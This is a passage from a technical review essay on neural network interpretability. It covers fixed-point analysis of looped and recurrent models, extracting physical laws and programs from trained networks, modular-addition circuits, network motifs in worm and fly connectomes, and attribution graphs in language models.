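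A model can settle on a wrong answer, however. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes a stable fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that a hierarchical reasoning model, which also reasons by updating hidden states, has several fixed points for a problem, some of them wrong solutions, and usually settles at the one nearest to its starting state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that different words in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and that the number has little relation to the word's position.

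Some states never settle. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews reports of states that orbit or drift steadily, and says it is unclear whether this motion helps the computation or merely prolongs it. Blayney and colleagues found that such cases are rare.

Blayney and colleagues cite none of the studies by Sussillo and his co-authors described above. They credit earlier machine learning work for the finding that looped transformers can reach fixed points. Fixed points and eigenvalues are textbook mathematics, so using them isn't reinvention, but Blayney and colleagues could have borrowed the search for states where the network's speed is low. They took the state after 128 loops as the fixed point, which finds attractors but not saddles. In a model with both right and wrong attractors, the saddles would help show where the boundary between them lies and how close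 a given problem comes to it.

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) cites Sussillo and Barak's paper and the monkey study, and uses this kind of analysis to predict how long a model takes. Kim trained very small looped transformers to report whether a signal was positive or negative. In many of them, a strong enough signal made the fixed point for the wrong answer meet a saddle and vanish, as in the one-unit example. Just beyond that critical strength, the state lingers near the ghost, and the time it takes doubles each time the distance to the critical strength shrinks to a quarter of its value. If problems are spread evenly in difficulty, the share still unsolved after *N* loops should fall as 1/*N*². At one point where the theory predicted 1%, Kim measured between 0.7% and 1.1%. The states had only 16 to 20 dimensions, and nobody has yet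 shown that the law holds in a large language model.

More often, researchers apply existing interpretability tools to the new models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) unrolls the loops into one deep stack of layers so that a tool for ordinary transformers works unchanged.

### Feeding text back in

Language models are recurrent in another sense, because each word they produce becomes part of their next input. Because the text keeps growing, the full state never returns to an earlier value, which makes this loop harder to analyze as a dynamical system.

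Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this obstacle by keeping the prompt fixed and feeding back one vector, the average of the word vectors weighted by the probabilities the model has just given them. The model then acts as a fixed rule on a continuous state. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the state either fell into a repeating loop of text or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature (which sets how evenly the model spreads its probabilities) and on a steering vector. For the smallest model, Jones proved that some of these loops are attractors. Changing only how the computer grouped its requests altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones notes that ordinary generation, where the text grows with each step, is a different system.

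Studies of ordinary text have had to use looser versions of the idea. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that repeatedly paraphrase their own output end up alternating between a few versions. Farid studied how GPT-2 and Pythia escape when they get stuck repeating a phrase. The chance of escape at each step is roughly e^(−gap/*T*), where *T* is the temperature and the gap is the difference in raw score between the repeated word and the highest-scoring alternative. With a gap of 5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes escape about 150 times less likely. The gap also widens as the phrase repeats, before levelling off. Farid built three controllers based on this theory. They broke the loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature, because the repeated phrase was still in the model's input.

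### Where the method runs out

Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and doubted whether the method would work on tasks that need many dimensions. A line is enough to separate two kinds of review, but *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that sorting texts into *N* categories generally takes an attractor with *N* − 1 dimensions, so a picture of the fixed points is not much help when there are many categories. A looped language model also has a separate vector for every word in its prompt. With 1,000 words and 4,096 numbers per vector, its state has about four million numbers. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) looks for low-dimensional curved surfaces that attract the state and fits non-linear models to the motion on them. This could reduce the errors that build up in linear approximations, but only if such surfaces exist.

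A further difficulty is that a network's fixed points depend on its input. Sussillo and Barak could ignore inputs that were brief pulses. They found separate fixed points for each constant input to a network that produced sine waves of 51 frequencies. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero, although a network processing a review gets a new word at every step. Looped models avoid the changing input, but each prompt has its own fixed points, and a pattern found for one prompt may not hold for the next.

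The results also describe the network's motion rather than its parts. Four different kinds of network kept a running score of each review as a position along a line, so finding the line doesn't tell a researcher which units or weights produce it. Good performance on a task doesn't reveal the motion either. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all ten answered every test problem correctly. As the signal strength varied, the wrong answer's fixed point met a saddle point and vanished in five of the networks. In one it became unstable and the state circled instead of settling, and in another it survived every strength tested. The other three had only one stable state to begin with.

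## Recovering physical quantities and equations from trained networks

Fixed points describe a recurrent network in terms of its own activations. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups of physicists and machine learning researchers developed different ways to describe networks using physical quantities and equations instead.

### Shrinking what a classifier can see

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they match. At low temperatures most of the spins line up, and above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, heat scrambles them. Physicists call these two states phases, and a quantity that is zero in one phase but not in the other is an order parameter. The Ising model's order parameter is the magnetisation, the absolute value of the average spin.

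In *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, Wetzel and Scherzer (2017) trained networks to recognise the phase from simulated 28 by 28 grids of spins. The first part of each network computes a number for every small patch of the grid, the second part averages those numbers, and the third turns the average into a probability. They retrained the networks with smaller patches to see when performance dropped.

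| Patch | Loss on new grids |
|---|---|
| Whole grid | 0.023 |
| Two neighbouring spins | 0.0000001 |
| One spin | 0.19 |
| Random guessing | 0.69 |

When each patch contains one spin, the network's output can depend only on the average spin. This is because a spin *s* is always +1 or −1, so *s*² = 1 and *s*³ = *s*, and any function of one spin reduces to a constant plus a multiple of *s*. Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the raw output against the magnetisation and got a straight line.

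With two spins, the only new term is the product of the neighbours, so that product must account for the improvement. Its average over the grid is the negative of the energy per spin, and the raw output also varied linearly with this average.

Each patch size required a new network, so these results show which information is sufficient for the task, but not which quantity the whole-grid network used.

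Wetzel and Scherzer's second test used SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simpler relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. One of its phases confines particles and the other does not. Each configuration had 1,024 points with 16 numbers apiece. A network could tell the phases apart using patches of two points adjacent in time, but did no better than guessing with single points. They trained a network on the two-point patches and fitted its raw output with a polynomial of 561 terms. Four terms had coefficients between 7.2 and 7.5 in size, and the others they list were below 0.3. Those four terms make up the Polyakov loop, the order parameter physicists already used. The output of the network given the whole configuration also correlated strongly with the Polyakov loop, so in this case the interpretation applies to that network too.

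### Turning messages into force laws

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data by combining variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. The number of candidate formulas grows so fast with the number of variables that the search fails when there are many. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to break the problem into smaller ones. If a law contains two unknown functions and the search must try a billion candidates for each, searching for both together means trying 10^18 pairs, while searching separately takes two billion attempts.

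They used a graph network, which suits particles that act on one another. One part, the message function, takes a pair of particles and produces a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part turns the sum into that particle's acceleration. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a network whose parts match the structure of the expected law.
2. Train it in a way that keeps the messages small.
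3. Fit a formula to each part separately by symbolic regression.
4. Replace the parts with their formulas and refit the constants to the data.

Even without being trained on forces, the network can be expected to encode them in its messages, because the forces on a particle add up and so do the messages. If the network predicts correctly for any number of particles, its second part must give the same result whether it is applied to the sum of the messages or to each message separately, with the results then added. The second part is therefore linear. If the messages also have as many components as the force, each message must be the true force multiplied by some invertible matrix. Chemists call the same freedom in the choice of matrix rotational ambiguity.

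The recovered formulas show it. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the displacements and *r* is the distance, one message component was approximately

(0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*)

The second bracket is the correct spring law. The first is an arbitrary mixture of the horizontal and vertical directions.

Symbolic regression returns a list of formulas, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. Cranmer and colleagues chose the one with the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added complexity. For a force that weakens as 1/*r*, raising the complexity from 14 to 16 cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47, while raising it to 22 only reduced it to 0.38. They therefore chose the formula at complexity 16, which has the correct form.

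They compared four ways of handling the messages on eight simulations:

| Messages | Force laws recovered | Prediction error, springs in 2D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components, unrestricted | 0 of 8 | 0.047 |
| As many components as the space has dimensions | 8 of 8 | 0.046 |
| 100 components, with a penalty on their total size | 6 of 8 | 0.045 |
| 100 random components, with a penalty on the information they carry | 4 of 8 | 1.7 |

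On the springs, the first three networks predicted almost equally well, but the method could not recover a law from the unrestricted one. So good predictions don't guarantee that the law is in a readable form. The restriction that worked every time requires knowing the number of dimensions in advance.

### A formula that outperforms its network

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo, using the masses, positions and velocities of its neighbours. They trained the network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. Only one of its 100 message components carried any information, and symbolic regression produced this formula for the excess density δ of halo *i*:

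*e*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*ᵢⱼ)^*C*₇)

δᵢ = *C*₁ + *e*ᵢ / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*ᵢ)

*M* is a halo's mass, *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the *C*s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The new formula may be less novel than it looks. The fitted exponent *C*₇ is 20.3, which makes the distance term almost a cutoff at a certain radius. A neighbour 10% inside that radius counts about 89% as much as one very close by, while one 10% outside counts only 13% as much. The hand-designed formula also adds up the masses within a radius, but Cranmer and colleagues fixed that radius at 20 units instead of fitting it. Some of the improvement could come from fitting the radius, and some from having seven constants instead of three.

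They also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and tested the results on those. It led to the same formula.

| | Error on the training range | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula remains accurate on unfamiliar inputs where the network fails, which makes it very useful to cosmologists. But this also means that it describes the network poorly on those inputs, where AI safety researchers most need an accurate description.

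### Comparing classifiers pair by pair

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) measured this kind of mismatch directly in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*. They studied jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Jets usually have two prongs if they come from a fast W boson and one if they come from an ordinary quark or gluon. Physicists tell the two kinds apart using observables, quantities calculated from the jet, such as its mass. A network given the jet as an image did slightly better than six standard observables combined, and Faucett and colleagues wanted to know why.

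The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen W jet a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. Two classifiers can have the same AUC and make different mistakes. For example, two W jets and two ordinary jets form four pairs with one jet of each kind. If each classifier misorders a different pair, both have an AUC of 0.75, but they agree on only two pairs. Faucett and colleagues called this rate of agreement the average decision ordering, or ADO. It is 1 if the classifiers order every pair alike and 0.5 if their orderings are unrelated.

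To find the missing observable, they collected pairs of jets that the image network and the six observables ordered differently. They then searched 7,545 candidates for the one whose ordering of those pairs best matched the image network's, and trained a new classifier with it as a seventh input. The selected observable gives extra weight to energetic particles and is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three separate directions, so it detects departures from a two-pronged shape.

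| Classifier | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six standard observables and the new one | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| 488 observables | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

Adding the seventh observable closed the performance gap with the image network but hardly changed how well the two classifiers agreed. The new classifier therefore does not fully reproduce the network, and Faucett and colleagues acknowledge that it still misses some of the network's information. The number of particles in the jet would also have worked as the seventh observable. It came third in the search and raised the AUC to 0.9525. The remaining 3% disagreement is hard to judge without knowing how often two image networks with different random starting weights would disagree.

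In another test, Faucett and colleagues started with only the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam, then added observables one at a time. Seven additions were enough to match the image network's AUC. When they guided the search with the correct labels instead of the network, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some pairs of a W jet and an ordinary jet look so alike that no classifier could order them correctly, and a search guided by labels keeps looking for observables that separate them. A search guided by the network can match the network's wrong ordering of such a pair and then turn to other pairs.

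The search adds one observable at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together. It would fail on the alga network, where neither nutrient alone predicts growth.

Interpretability researchers could use the ADO or a similar measure. Bricken and colleagues judged their sparse autoencoder partly by how much of the language model's performance remained when they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. As with the AUC, a good result on this test would not show that the model was still making the same decisions.

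### What physics makes easier

Physicists can rule out many explanations before looking at a network. For example, a formula that adds a mass to a distance can't be right, because the units don't match. AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, uses units to narrow its search. Faucett's candidate observables have no units, so none of them could directly pick out the W boson's mass of 80.4 GeV, which is why the second search began with mass and momentum. Units aren't essential, though, since the variables in Cranmer's particle simulations had none.

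Symmetry helps more. The laws of the Ising model are the same everywhere on the grid, so Wetzel and Scherzer could average over patches. The same force law governs every pair of particles, so Cranmer's graph network applies one message function to all of them. Words in a sentence aren't interchangeable as these patches and pairs are.

Physicists can also check a recovered equation against textbooks, but only if it expresses a law they already know, so this check doesn't work for the dark matter formula. Geoscientists have had to build artificial data sets to test their interpretations.

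Even in physics, the right variables aren't always obvious from the data. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a particle with mass *m* and charge *q*. A network could store *m* + *q* and *m* − *q* instead without losing any information. Physicists prefer mass and charge because some questions depend on only one of them, while few if any depend only on the sum. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues built this preference into a network in which one part describes the system and several others answer different questions, each using as few of the stored numbers as possible. Like the chemists' second lamp, the extra questions help to single out one description among equivalent ones. A similar test might help choose between rival dictionaries for a language model, if researchers could find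 tasks that depend on one proposed feature but not another.

### Addition on a circle

The closest thing to a recovered law in mechanistic interpretability comes from arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

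From the weights and activations, they worked out that the model places each number on a circle and adds angles. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The score for each possible answer *c* is then approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five frequencies *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 when *c* is correct. A single cosine with *k* = 1 would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. With the model's five frequencies, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

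The formula explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores, and using it in place of those scores reduced the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. These ablations are stronger evidence than a good fit alone because they show that the model depends on the five frequencies.

Other networks do the same sum differently. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Tegmark and Jacob Andreas described two algorithms they called the clock and the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock adds the two angles, as Nanda's model does, while the pizza treats the two points on the circle as arrows from the centre and adds the arrows. The resulting arrow gets shorter as the points move apart and vanishes if they are opposite, so the network needs other frequencies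 to cover such cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that training settings can determine which algorithm a network learns.

Researchers can easily mistake the clock algorithm for the pizza algorithm, and vice versa. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the pizza algorithm, and that the pizza's formulas explain 81% of the variance in data generated by the clock algorithm. A better test is to add the pizza's terms to the clock's and see whether the fit improves. Doing so raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza data, but by at most 0.12 points for the networks in that study.

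Large language models may use neither method for everyday cycles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" and "five days after Wednesday" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. An algorithm recovered from one network may be only one of several ways to do the task, unlike the laws physicists recover, which are supposed to hold everywhere.

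### From a network to a program

Nanda and colleagues did their reverse engineering by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* and produced working Python code. They looked for the smallest network that performed a task perfectly. Its weights usually looked random, because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. They therefore transformed the weights into a standard simple form, a step they compare to gauge fixing in physics.

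For example, when the task was to add up the last five numbers, the program extracted with the simplification stored those numbers and added them, while the one extracted without it was full of constants like 198 and 483.

The next step is to find whole numbers or bits encoded in the activations. If a unit only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several units, the search is for a tilted grid of points. The network can then be rewritten as a table of rules for moving between states, and symbolic regression finds the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. For the harder cases, Michaud and colleagues used the search from AI Feynman.

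The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including three simulations based on Newton's laws. For binary addition, it recovered the procedure children learn, with a carried digit. A formal proof showed that the program works for numbers of any length, which testing the network on examples could not have established. The method failed when networks were too noisy for it to assign every state the right whole number. It also could not represent the continuous quantities that some networks stored, as in the task of finding the most frequent number so far. The benchmark left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to networks that make no mistakes.

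C. Lee Giles and colleagues had already used part of the method in 1992, when they extracted finite-state machines, which are tables of the same kind, from trained recurrent networks by dividing the space of hidden states into regions. Michaud and colleagues don't cite that work. Starting from it might have saved them some effort, but it would not have given them the formulas, which were their main addition.

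They do credit physics, citing Cranmer's work and describing their own method as extending symbolic regression to programs with loops. The two fields also share people. Tegmark, a physicist, helped write AI Feynman, the clock and pizza paper, the program extraction paper and, with Marks, the study of truth directions. Liu and Eric Michaud worked with Tegmark on a 2022 theory of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. Nanda and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists it among studies that found numbers arranged in a circle. Tegmark, Liu, Michaud and Jesse Thaler, who co-wrote the jet study, have all belonged to the same institute for AI and fundamental physics.

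### Physicists and AI safety research

Influence in the other direction, from mechanistic interpretability to physics, is harder to establish. Physicists could hardly have cited mechanistic interpretability in 2017, and the first articles under that name appeared only months before the papers by Cranmer and Faucett. By 2025 there was much more to cite. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish mechanistic interpretation, which explains a model through its internal operations, from functional interpretation, which looks for a description of the whole function from input to output. Most of the physicists' methods above are functional. The review's chapter on existing methods has headings for feature importance, latent representations and methods based on second derivatives, but none for circuits or sparse autoencoders. We can't tell from the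 headings how often the review cites AI safety work, though Liu, one of its five authors, had taken part in the research on modular addition. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues also write that physicists have yet to make interpretable AI a distinct subfield, while chemists and materials scientists have promoted it more actively.

A group that includes Michaud has since proposed a different role for physics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should look for laws of training, which they call learning mechanics, as well as for the laws inside particular networks. They point to five kinds of progress:

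- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly;
- limits, such as infinitely wide layers, that make the mathematics easier, as physicists do when they treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules;
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a model's size to its performance;
- ways to separate the effects of training settings from the rest of the process;
- patterns that recur across different models and tasks.

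Proponents of learning mechanics say that mechanistic interpretability is the biology of deep learning and that learning mechanics should be its physics. Every weight and activation can be measured, so they see the obstacle as complexity rather than a lack of data. They want a theory that predicts averages and other broad statistics, much as thermodynamics predicts pressure without following each molecule.

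Such a theory might explain why networks tend to learn circles for modular addition, but it wouldn't necessarily predict that a particular network would use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Simon and colleagues also expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, the kind from which researchers have so far recovered the clearest formulas.

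## What wiring diagrams of brains teach about circuits in models

By 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the synapses between them, using electron microscope images of thin slices of the animal. Forty years later, researchers still can't explain the worm's behaviour from that map alone. AI researchers now draw similar diagrams of the parts of a language model that produce an answer, and some of the lessons from the worm apply to them.

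### What the worm's map leaves out

The images show that two neurons are connected, but not whether the synapse excites or inhibits, and they show its strength only roughly. A map of the alga network without its weights would show two nutrients connected to two units, and both units connected to the output. If unit B raised the output instead of lowering it, the prediction for water with both nutrients would be 1.95 instead of 0.05, but the map would look the same.

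In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (May 2026), Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues used predicted signs for the worm's 3,638 chemical connections. The predictions depend on which transmitter the first neuron releases and which receptor genes are active in the second. Of these connections, 1,555 are predicted to be excitatory and 553 inhibitory. The signs of the other 1,530, or 42%, remain unknown.

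Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses and change how other neurons respond. If such a chemical made unit B harder to excite, the effect would be like lowering B's bias from −9 to −15. B would stop suppressing the prediction of growth, and the prediction for water with both nutrients would rise to 0.95 without a change in the wiring.

Each neuron's dynamics matter as well. The recurrent unit that could store one bit had a weight of 2 onto itself. With a weight of 0.5, its state would decay to zero from any starting point, so a researcher whose map shows only that the connection exists can't tell whether the unit has a memory.

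Researchers have all of this information for a language model. They know the sign and size of every weight, no chemicals leak between units, and they can run the exact rule that updates the activations as often as they like. But they still have to work out what all the numbers do together, which was already hard with the eight numbers in the alga network. Attention also makes one word's influence on another depend on the text, somewhat as a chemical can change a synapse, although researchers can calculate the change in a language model.

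Choosing the units of a circuit is harder in artificial networks than in brains. A worm's nervous system comes divided into cells, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that neither neurons nor attention heads are natural units of a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that even a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

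### Counting small patterns

Without signs or strengths, one can still look for wiring patterns that occur unusually often. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, counted every pattern of three or four connected nodes in networks of neurons, genes, species and electronic components. They then shuffled each network's connections many times, keeping the number of connections into and out of every node, and counted again. A pattern that is significantly more common in the real network is a motif. Its z-score measures the excess in standard deviations:

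*z* = (count in the real network − average count in the shuffled networks) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Their version of the worm's map had 252 neurons or groups of neurons and 509 connections, each made of at least five synapses.

| Pattern | Connections | Worm | Shuffled | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | X→Y, X→Z, Y→Z | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Bi-fan | X→Z, X→W, Y→Z, Y→W | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
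| Bi-parallel | X→Y, X→Z, Y→W, Z→W | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

The feedforward loop and the bi-fan were also motifs in the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Milo and colleagues suggested that feedforward loops filter out brief signals. If Z responds only when X and Y are both active, and Y is slow to start, a short burst from X ends before Y becomes active. This explanation requires Y to excite Z. If Y inhibits Z, a short burst gets through and a lasting signal is cut short, so the same wiring can have opposite effects.

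A network of six neurons is small enough to list every possible shuffle of its connections. Neurons A, B and C are in a worm's head, where A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. This arrangement is called a feedforward loop, and D, E and F form a second one in the tail. If no neuron connects to itself and no pair connects in both directions, 24 graphs keep every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. Four of them, including the original, contain two feedforward loops, and the other 20 contain none. The average is 0.33 loops per graph and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the original network has *z* = (2 − 0.33) / 0.75 = 2.2.

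One in six of the shuffled networks has as many loops as the real one. Calculating the probability from the z-score would give only about 1%, because that calculation assumes the loop counts follow a bell curve. It is therefore safer to count how often the shuffled networks match the real one, as Milo and colleagues did.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Neurons in a worm tend to connect to their neighbours. If every connection in the six-neuron example must stay within the head or within the tail, only the original graph is possible. The expected number of loops is then two, the same as the observed number, so the loops no longer count as a motif.

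Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) made this objection to the worm results in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with connections less likely between distant nodes. This procedure doesn't favour any pattern for its function, yet all three of the worm's motifs appeared, with z-scores above 2. The shuffling had broken up the local clusters, so any network with such clusters would seem to have motifs.

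They also grew networks by adding nodes that were more likely to connect to well-connected ones. Feedforward loops were too common when the connections ran from older nodes to newer ones, and too rare when the directions were random. Neither result depended on what the loops might be useful for.

The grid shows that distance alone can produce the worm's motifs, but not that it accounts for all of their excess. Distance does explain a lot in mammals. *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* models the mouse cortex with connections that become exponentially rarer with distance. This model reproduces the frequencies of three-node patterns much better than one that ignores distance.

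Researchers can also test whether large patterns are more common than expected from the smaller patterns they contain. In *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*, Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii (2004) found that some patterns of two, three and four neurons in the worm were more common than expected, but no patterns of five neurons were.

Szilagyi and colleagues avoided the problem of distance by leaving the wiring alone and shuffling only the signs. Their main method reassigned transmitters among the neurons and worked out the signs again from the receptors. By this method, 38 of 710 signed three-neuron patterns were over-represented. When they instead shuffled the signs directly, keeping the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections, 147 were. The second method can give a neuron inputs that its receptors don't allow, which may make the real worm look more unusual than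 it is.

They also tested whether unknown or wrong signs could have affected the results. Most of the motifs survived this test, but the positive feedforward loop, one of the two patterns in the paper's title, did not.

### From a worm to a fly

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain appeared in October 2024. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has, with 54.5 million synapses between them. A program segmented the neurons in the images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The map includes more than 8,400 cell types and a predicted transmitter for each neuron.

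This map of the fly brain comes from a single female, but its strong connections and the numbers of cells of each type largely agree with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain where the two overlap. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which the fly needs for learning smells, vary much more. The map also contains motif-like patterns. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, 13.8% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, more than in shuffled networks that keep each neuron's number of connections.

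Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network from a map of part of the fly's visual system and used training to estimate what the map leaves out. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable numbers, because neurons of the same type share their properties. They trained it to detect motion in videos, not to imitate recordings from flies, but its neurons' activity still agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In simulations, this approach worked better when neurons had few connections.

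Researchers already knew that this part of the brain detects motion, so they could use the task to make up for much of the missing information about synapses and dynamics. Nobody can specify the task so precisely for most of the worm's neurons or most parts of a language model.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested whether the fly's wiring is especially good for detecting motion by training the same network with real and with random wiring. When both versions started from settings already trained on the real wiring, the error after five training steps was 0.514 with real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. When they started from the same untrained settings, the difference in error disappeared, along with 97% of the difference in average activity. Shuffling the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections removed the remaining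 difference in activity.

Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, so the real wiring might still help with longer training. The stricter shuffle swapped pairs of connections 250,000 times, which left at least two thirds of the original wiring in place. This weakens the comparison with shuffled wiring but not the result about error, because the gap in error had already disappeared in the comparison with completely random wiring. The experiment doesn't contradict Lappalainen's, because it measured how fast the network learned, not how well it predicted a real fly's activity.

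Dean Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how strongly neurons in a living fly affect one another. They would use light to stimulate neurons at random, record the responses and fit a linear model, using the wiring diagram as a starting assumption about which effects are likely. The diagram reduces the data needed because most pairs of neurons have no direct connection. So far they have validated the method only in simulations. Researchers can already make the same kind of measurement on an AI model with activation patching.

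### Circuits in image and language models

*Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) brought biology's idea of a motif to deep learning. It examined whether training produces motifs in networks where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Every possible pattern is present in such a network, so the answer depends on which weights count as connections.

The following year, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues borrowed the term from biology in their first article on circuits. They described several recurring designs in an image classifier. In one, separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into a unit that responds to either. They recognised these designs by studying the weights, not by counting them in shuffled networks. They also listed superposition, using the car detector and the dog neurons as the example.

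Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, show how a language model reached a particular answer. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output as a sum of features rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. They then run a prompt and fix the attention weights at the values they took, so that each feature affects later ones almost linearly. The strength of a connection between two features is the sum over all linear paths between them, a definition that *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also uses. Finally, the researchers remove the weak connections.

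For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the attribution graph contains features for Texas that lead to "Austin". A different prompt has a different graph, so an attribution graph is more like a record of which synapses carried signals during a single movement than like a connectome. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to particular words, which may be the most interesting part of the computation.

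These graphs can be too large to read, and one solution is to train models with fewer connections. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Removing the few units in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, which is good evidence that the model relies on them.

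*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* explains many of the remaining weights one at a time, which did not work for an ordinary model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention* trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse, rather than its weights. In ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

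A readable circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary, dense model does the task the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore also train sparse models together with linear maps that translate the sparse models' activations into those of an existing dense model and back.

### Shuffled graphs for language models

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. Circuits that programmers built into a model by hand passed, while those that researchers discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. These tests check whether a circuit performs its proposed function, but researchers need to compare the model's wiring with shuffled graphs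 if they claim that a pattern is unusually common or that the wiring has a special overall shape.

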